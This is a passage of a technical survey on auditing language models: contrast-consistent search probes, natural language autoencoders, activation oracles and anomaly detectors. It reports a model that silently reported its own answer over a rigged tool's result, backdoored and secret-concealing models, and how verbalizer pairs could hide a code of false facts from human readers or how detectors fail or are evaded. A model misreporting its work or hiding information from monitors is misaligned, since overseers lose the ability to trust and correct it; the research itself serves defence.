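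*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss without detecting knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let $f(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if not. Let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be the question answered "yes" and "no". A probe with $p(x^+) = f(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - f(q)$ is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such property or that training would find it. Both depend on which properties are prominent in the activations.

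Experiments showed that training does find irrelevant properties. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. On the language model Chinchilla, CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead mentioned the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and not the review's sentiment. Principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and finds the direction of greatest variation, made similar predictions to CCS. CCS's results apparently depended mostly on the contrast pairs and very little on the consistency loss.

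*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how "Banana" can affect the probe even though the word appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out. A model can also represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present, and these combinations can differ between the two texts. The paper proposes removing the distracting features before training the probe.

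That may help with random words, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain. A capable model probably represents what other people and groups believe, because this helps it predict their writing. Those beliefs satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge, so adding more rules would not necessarily separate the two. CCS also requires someone to write the pairs. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, it needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, which an auditor cannot construct for a flaw nobody has thought of.

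## Reconstructing activations through text

The methods described so far all give the auditor numbers to interpret, such as the strength of an SAE feature or the output of a probe. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a pair of language models to turn an activation into an English description and then reconstruct the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, two months after Slava Chalnev independently proposed a similar one.

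### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The first model, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the target model. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, using a placeholder token where the vector should go. A language model normally looks up each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation $h$, scaled to a fixed length. The verbalizer then generates a description $z$ of four or five short passages.

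The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer $h$ came from. It processes the description $z$ inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate $\hat h$. The reconstructor receives neither the original text nor $h$, so all its information about $h$ must come from $z$.

Training begins with a warm start, because an unmodified copy of the model has never received a late activation as an embedding and writes nonsense when given one. The researchers cut passages of text at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage up to the cut. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this, the pair typically has an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

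The main stage needs no summaries. For each batch of new activations, the verbalizer writes descriptions and both models learn from the result:

- **Regression.** The reconstructor takes one gradient step to reduce the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, with the descriptions as its inputs and the real activations as its targets.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, and a gradient can't pass through that sampling. The researchers therefore use the negative of the error as a reward.

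For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training compares their errors. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The average is 0.35, so training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $V_0$ its warm-started version and $R$ the reconstructor, the verbalizer's goal is roughly

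$$\max_V\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[-\|h - R(z)\|^2\big] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(V\,\|\,V_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those of $V_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The published NLAs ended training with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

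### How much guidance goes in

The method uses no labeled activations, but it does rely on guidance to keep the descriptions readable. The reconstruction error would be just as low if the descriptions were gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The descriptions are readable because Claude's summaries were readable and the KL penalty penalizes departures from their style.

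The summaries also include guesses about the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude only the text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They accept that this introduces unknown biases.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much of this guidance survives training. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only Claude's summaries. In one run, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into each summary, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 200 steps. Descriptions were limited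 to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help reconstruction were taking up room.

Falsehoods lasted much longer in another run, in which the researchers told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. The resulting NLA had an FVE of 0.33 at the start of reinforcement learning and 0.68 at the end, compared with 0.61 and 0.70 for the normal NLA. Only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Reconstruction can therefore be nearly as good even when almost everything in the description is wrong.

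This is probably because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. In earlier work, deleting the final part of a description, which covers the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the rest barely affected it. Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on only that final part, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

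### A reply in Russian to an English prompt

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker.

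The model replied in Russian to one prompt that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions had also referred to Russian before that word appeared, so the word doesn't seem to explain the reply. They suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's "real" language from faint signs. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

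That confirms the cause without our having to trust the NLA. It is less clear whether the NLA was needed to find it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave older Claude models a short description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put the faulty translations among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have made guessing easier. Three of them had also worked on the original NLA paper.

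### A tool result of 492 reported as 491

In the second case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that stored answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned in advance to deceive.

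They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each learned feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem. Both the stored answer and the tool's answer influenced the report, but the stored answer had more influence. The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test whether "deception" is the right word for what happened at the final token.

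Here too, a model could have guessed the main cause. Both Opus models in Karvonen and colleagues' test named it first in all ten attempts. An NLA could still help an auditor decide which of several guesses to investigate. In both cases, a different method then settled the question.

### Tests for a private code

Two models trained together could develop a code that a human reader would misunderstand. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information were hidden in word choice or order, FVE should fall sharply. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing contradictions reduced FVE much more, but those changes also delete information.

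Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result on one of the released NLAs. When an unrelated model rewrote a description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's description.

These tests would miss a code made of false facts. Suppose the pair uses "harbour" whenever a story takes place in a forest. A paraphrase would keep the harbour, and a French translation would change it to "port". The reconstructor could still recover the forest from either version, but a human reader would think the story takes place at a harbour.

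Something like this happened in the artificial experiments in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026). The texts came from templates with slots filled in, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then scored the descriptions with a reconstructor that had never been trained with that verbalizer. In the slots carrying a code, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Replacing the reconstructor is therefore a stronger test than paraphrasing, though it requires an extra training run. Nobody has reported codes of this kind in a full-sized NLA.

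### False claims about the text

NLAs often invent details, which researchers call confabulation. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Zhang and Turner, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or other entity and 24% of claims about specific details. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage never mentions.

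*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why themes are more reliable than specific details. The source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the last clause gave someone's real name, but it supplied three different names, all wrong. An activation may well carry the idea of "a person's real name" without enough detail to spell it, so the verbalizer makes up a name.

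Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims from the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. A theme present in all ten activations should keep coming up, while an invented name tends to change from one description to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, therefore recommends reading for themes and confirming findings by other means.

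A claim that recurs across an NLA's descriptions can still be wrong, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Gemma 3 27B looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" although the user had named no channel. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. A second model relying on these descriptions wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

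More training doesn't seem to fix confabulation. The rate of false claims stayed about the same in Anthropic's NLAs, and in Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing errors increased as FVE did. They also tested four NLAs released by Anthropic and found that the text didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims. Their measure is strict, so a correct statement about what the model predicted would come next might count as unsupported because it isn't in the text.

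### Why reconstruction tolerates falsehoods

In its announcement, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Text could do this without explaining the activation, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

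Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn pairs of descriptions into activations, then checked which was closer to the real activation. The NLA's description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, the original was closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test also relied on the original claim being true. Where it was already false, the test compared two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

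Dingeto ran a larger check of this kind on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since the test often missed even a topic that the activation was known to contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge any single claim.

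The objective can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Activations in an NLA have length 1. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that a description $z$ might refer to, the best possible reconstruction has an expected error of

$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-u\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|.$$

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by including it.

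The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right, so it earns a reward. Compared with the ordinary NLA, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% on Gemma 3 12B, though most claims still lacked support. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text.

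### Whether the verbalizer adds knowledge of its own

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, a capable language model, could make true claims about the text by inferring details that the activation doesn't contain. Such claims are harder to catch than false ones. Dingeto's results suggest that this guessing is common, since probes recovered few specific facts from the Qwen activations that the released NLA described confidently.

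*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older kinds of verbalizer, one with no special training and one trained to answer questions about activations. On factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, the trained verbalizer averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also averaged 64% when given the text without the activations, so the score is not evidence of what the activations contained.

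They then trained a target model on biographies of made-up people whose tastes didn't match the stereotypes their names suggest. The verbalizers mostly failed to report what the target had learned, and their answers matched the stereotypes better than the biographies. When the facts were entirely invented, neither verbalizer got any right. In the reverse test, the verbalizers had learned the invented facts but the target had not. The trained verbalizer still gave those facts as answers between 12% and 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses.

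An NLA's verbalizer starts with the same knowledge as its target, which avoids the first problem but makes the second harder to rule out. In the audit of the organism trained to please reward models, both the target and the verbalizer had learned about the fictitious Oxford study. The activation might have contained only "chocolate in a recipe", with the verbalizer adding that this is a known reward-model bias. The verbalizer didn't mention reward models at a later layer, which is some evidence against this, since a verbalizer that was adding associations should have added them there too. If the verbalizer did add the association, the auditor would still have learned something true about what the organism had learned, but not that the organism was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

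A cleaner test uses a verbalizer that can get the secret only from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between an original model's activations and those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models. An NLA built for the original model would meet that condition.

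A model may contain information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether an NLA would detect such information, so a description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### The cost of a description

Training takes a lot of compute because it involves reinforcement learning on two language models. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start.

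Running the NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation takes about 500,000 generated tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Audits often involve longer transcripts, so the auditor has to choose which tokens to describe and may miss the important one. An SAE or a linear probe needs only a small calculation for each activation, so the auditor can run it on every token and use the results to choose which ones to describe with the NLA.

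### Activation oracles

Researchers usually train activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, on conversations where an instruction determines the answer. For example, if the system prompt told the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, researchers know what the oracle should answer when asked for the topic. Because this training needs known answers, it can only cover things researchers can set up.

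The first stage can be self-supervised, with the model trained to predict surrounding text as described earlier. In one version, PastLens, the model must reproduce between 1 and 50 of the tokens before the activation. This objective rewards recovering what the target model read, while an NLA's objective also rewards capturing what the target added while processing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA verbalizers and PastLens models for Opus 4.6 as starting points for question answering, fine-tuning both on the same questions and answers. Every oracle that started from an NLA verbalizer did better than one without earlier training on activations. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and sometimes the warm start alone gave better results. PastLens was often about as good and took less compute. But in one test, models trained on two or three million PastLens examples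 tried to recite the preceding text instead of answering the question.

Rephrasing a question also moved the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. The oracles confabulated too, and their mistakes were harder to spot because the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian might answer yes simply because that is a plausible reply. An NLA gets no such hint, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence.

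### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether any of these tools helps explain behaviour that nobody planted. They collected surprising replies to mostly real user prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often each behaviour occurred after the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.814 using the transcript alone. With one tool added, its AUROC was 0.808 for an NLA, 0.810 for an activation oracle and 0.812 for an SAE. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, adding the NLA reduced its AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

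The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but they almost never connected the two. They explicitly stated the cause for three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools had done well on model organisms. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, in the activations, and an auditor can notice it just by reading the tools' output. The causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt already, so an auditor learns nothing from seeing them mentioned. A hidden aim that surfaces in unrelated conversations would be more like the first case, so an NLA has a better chance of exposing it than of explaining why a model misread a function's parameter names.

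## Scoring inputs for anomalies

An NLA is too slow to run on every token of a long transcript, so an auditor with a million logged conversations needs a faster way to choose which ones to read. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the auditor fits a score to activations from the trusted set, computes it for every other input, and investigates those that score above a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold by choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms, such as 1%, and finding the score that 1% of held-out trusted inputs exceed.

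Anomaly scoring needs no examples of the flaw, unlike some detectors that sound similar. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects "abnormal" behaviour from hidden states, but trains its classifier on labelled jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on only one labelled backdoor and uses it to detect others that were not in the training data. An auditor could plant a backdoor to get such labels, but this would help only with flaws that work in a similar way.

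### Five scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation $h$ lies from the trusted mean $\mu$, allowing for how much trusted activations vary in each direction:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. A shift of 0.5 counts as 10 along a direction whose standard deviation is 0.05, but only as 0.1 along one whose standard deviation is 5. Squared reconstruction error has no such adjustment, so it can miss small shifts in directions that are normally quiet. Those directions may matter most. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next, and locates the clearest signs of misbehaviour in the coordinates that vary least on clean inputs.

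With 4,096 coordinates per activation, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer trusted activations than coordinates. Researchers address this by blending $\Sigma$ with a simpler matrix or by keeping only the variances, which discards all correlations between coordinates.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares an activation with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set:

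$$\text{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(h)} \frac{\delta(o)}{\delta(h)}.$$

Here $N_k(h)$ contains the $k$ nearest trusted activations, and $\delta$ is the local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. A typical activation scores about 1 and an isolated one scores more. Suppose the trusted activations form two tight clusters, at $-10$ and $10$ along some direction. An activation at 0 is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its LOF is high because its nearest neighbours are far from it but close to one another.

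Reconstruction error is the squared distance $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ between an activation and a network's reconstruction of it. A diffusion model's loss is a similar measure. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) combines an SAE's reconstruction error with the number and rarity of its active features into an "energy score". The reasoning is that an input that needs many features, or that the SAE reconstructs poorly, would take many bits to describe and is therefore improbable.

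An SAE also allows a simpler score, the number of features active on an input that never fired on the trusted set $T$:

$$s(h) = \#\{\,i : z_i(h) > 0 \text{ and } z_i(h') = 0 \text{ for every } h' \in T\,\}.$$

This gives the auditor a list of features to read along with the alarm. But a harmless feature that fires on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never firing in a trusted set of 1,000 inputs, so a small trusted set will put many harmless features on the list.

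The fifth score is likelihood. The auditor fits a model of the probability density $p$ and uses $-\log p(h)$, so improbable activations score high. One such model is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps activations to a simple distribution with a known density. A language model can also score the text itself. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and measured its perplexity on new conversations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It detected flattery fairly well, because flattery affects the wording of a whole reply. It detected lies about failed function calls poorly, because averaging over the conversation made the few unusual tokens hard to detect.

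### When a learned score is worth training

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that if the activations follow a normal distribution, their negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

The Mahalanobis distance also covers the broken correlation from the earlier example, where two standardised coordinates had a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ and the values were 2 and $-2$:

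$$d^2 = x_1^2 + \frac{(x_2 - \rho x_1)^2}{1-\rho^2} = 4 + 76 = 80.$$

The second term is the square of 8.7, the number of standard deviations by which the masked prediction missed. For the ordinary pair $(2, 2)$, $d^2$ is 4.2. The same formula extends to any number of coordinates, with one term for the error in predicting each coordinate from those before it. On normally distributed data, a masked autoencoder could therefore do no better than a mean and a covariance matrix. It can do better only if the activations have some other structure, such as clusters or curves, that anomalies violate.

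Chen and colleagues compared label-free detectors. Their best method sorts safe activations into clusters, adjusts an SAE to each cluster, and scores new inputs by reconstruction error. On the five models with at least eight billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where the SAE method caught 62% of unsafe inputs and the Mahalanobis distance caught 48%. However, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to raw activations, without an SAE, had an AUROC of 0.903 and caught 61%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from allowing for more than one kind of normal input.

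More elaborate learning methods can also fail. Chen and colleagues tested Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point, and its AUROC on the same five models ranged from 0.39 to 0.67.

Results from robotics are mixed. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared two learned scores with the Mahalanobis distance for detecting when a robot was failing at a task. One did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on most tasks and the other was inconsistent, so the paper recommends the Mahalanobis distance as the default. But in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance tended to overfit the data used to set its threshold. A network's error in predicting its own future internal states was more reliable, with over 90% accuracy on each of successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases.

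### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI ran the most thorough test on language models, using models that apply a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced the first such models, which used only two names, "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for the faulty rule. In the addition task, for example, when the prompt contains "Bob", the model adds one to the first digit of every sum, so it answers 36 for 12 + 14.

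Using one name for each role made detection too easy, because a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each role. Their trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, and their test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each role. On Mistral 7B, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it often fell sharply, so part of the earlier success evidently came from the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

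On Llama 3.1 8B, the outcome depended much more on the task than on the detector. The table gives AUROCs, with scores combined across layers, for the tasks where Llama had learned the faulty rule:

| Task | Mahalanobis, raw activations | LOF, raw activations | Unseen SAE features | Mahalanobis, flow outputs | Flow density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.489 |
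| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.426 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.497 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.472 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.565 |

The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.741 over all ten tasks. The count of unseen SAE features and the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs both averaged 0.737. These averages somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because they include three tasks on which Llama never learned to treat the two sets of names differently, so there was no anomaly to detect.

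Neither the SAE nor the flow, both trained on the original Llama before fine-tuning, improved on the raw activations. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that, on matching layers, the Mahalanobis distance gave nearly identical results on every dataset before and after the flow transformed the activations. The flow's density was a poor score by itself. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from the flow's training distribution, so low density no longer distinguished Bob from Alice. An auditor who downloads a density model trained on general text could have the same problem.

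The detectors also made very similar distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF and 0.99 with that of the SAE count, so running several of them gives an auditor little extra protection. Scores based on attribution, which estimate how much each attention head affects the answer, were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation scores did not improve detection.

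### What decided success

Results on Mistral 7B show that the failures on Llama were not inherent in the tasks. On city populations, detectors averaged 0.909 on Mistral and 0.494 on Llama. Among the population questions, the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy ones and never for her hard ones, so a detector fitted to the easy questions might flag the hard ones even though nothing was wrong. This imbalance can't fully explain the failure on Llama, because Mistral's questions had it too.

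A better predictor of success was how far apart the model placed the two kinds of prompt:

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the denominator is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. An auditor can't compute $S$ in advance, since it requires labelled examples of the anomaly, so nothing warns the auditor that a particular flaw is one of the undetectable ones.

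On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree, so the detectors' success also doesn't show that they found wrong answers. These results are consistent with detecting a different method of reaching an answer, which is the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection, but also with detecting a type of name. Modular addition suggests that name detection is a real possibility, because detectors did well on it even though Mistral had hardly learned the faulty rule.

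EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that scoring many inputs together worked better than scoring them one at a time. The best batch method finds directions in which unlabelled test activations vary more than trusted ones, and its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An auditor can use such a method on old logs, but a monitor that has to stop the first bad reply can't. The method still did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, and EleutherAI gave this line of work a lower priority.

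### Comparing inputs through the model's weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* takes a different approach and doesn't use activations. It tests whether an input depends on the same weights as the trusted inputs. The procedure makes about 1,000 small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to the original values. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted input and on the input under test, treating the model's original answer as the correct one. The anomaly score is the average correlation between these losses, with its sign reversed:

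$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_t\big[\ell(z_i; w_t),\; \ell(x; w_t)\big],$$

where $w_t$ are the weights after change $t$ and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted inputs.

Suppose four changes raise the loss on a trusted input by 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. If they raise the loss on the new input by 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the correlation is 1, which suggests that both answers rely on the same weights. If the increases on the new input are instead 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation is 0, and the new answer probably relies on different weights.

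One would expect low correlations because a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that ordinary answers barely use. In an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, the paper ranked directions in weight space by how strongly the trusted loss curves along them. Capturing 90% of the gradient took the first 208 directions for clean images and the first 1,605 for backdoored ones. Nobody has confirmed this pattern in a large language model.

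Functional attribution did best where activation scores failed. In Gemma 2 2B, the simple backdoor made the model write a hostile sentence whenever a fixed tag appeared in the prompt. Once the model had learned this well, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943, close to that of the variational autoencoder described earlier. With the complex backdoor, every prompt began with a short biography, and the model wrote the hostile sentence only if the biography described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance then fell to 0.554 and the autoencoder was also near chance, while functional attribution scored 0.982. The activation scores probably failed because the model also has to work out the person's occupation on normal prompts, so its activations on a triggered prompt look ordinary. Activation detectors also get worse when someone has trained the model to evade them.

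Functional attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but that test was easier than EleutherAI's because it used one name for each role and questions of the same difficulty throughout, and activation detectors already succeed on arithmetic. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to score one input on Gemma 2 2B with an H100 GPU, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 26 seconds.

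### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Even a detector with a high AUROC can bury an auditor in false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs. A million inputs contain 100 anomalies and 999,900 normal inputs, so the detector gives 95 hits and 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

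Catching every anomaly would add only five hits. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 without the detector missing more anomalies. Setting a threshold that precisely requires a large trusted set, because only about one in 10,000 held-out inputs would exceed it.

AUROC gives little information about performance at low false-alarm rates. On Gemma 4 26B, two of Chen and colleagues' label-free detectors had similar AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.901. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first caught 26% of unsafe inputs and the second 64%.

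A second detector could recheck the alarms, as the functional-attribution paper suggests for its own method. At 12 seconds each, the 10,094 alarms would take about 34 hours on one GPU, while the full million inputs would take 139 days. If the second detector also caught 95% of anomalies and flagged 1% of normal inputs, and if its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 hits and 100 false alarms would remain. It is doubtful that the errors would be independent. Two activation detectors with a correlation of 0.99 would mostly make the same mistakes, and how far functional attribution avoids this is still unknown.

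An auditor can also use a list that is 99% false alarms. An auditor who only wants to know whether a flaw exists needs to find just one case, and 100 randomly chosen alarms have a 61% chance of including a real case, compared with 1% for 100 randomly chosen inputs. The auditor still has to recognise the flaw, which may be difficult if the reply looks harmless.

### Unusual inputs and habitual flaws

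The calculation above treats every anomaly as worth finding, but many unusual inputs are harmless. Feng and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Adding the score raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8% across seven kinds of failure missing from the training data. It also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none of them.

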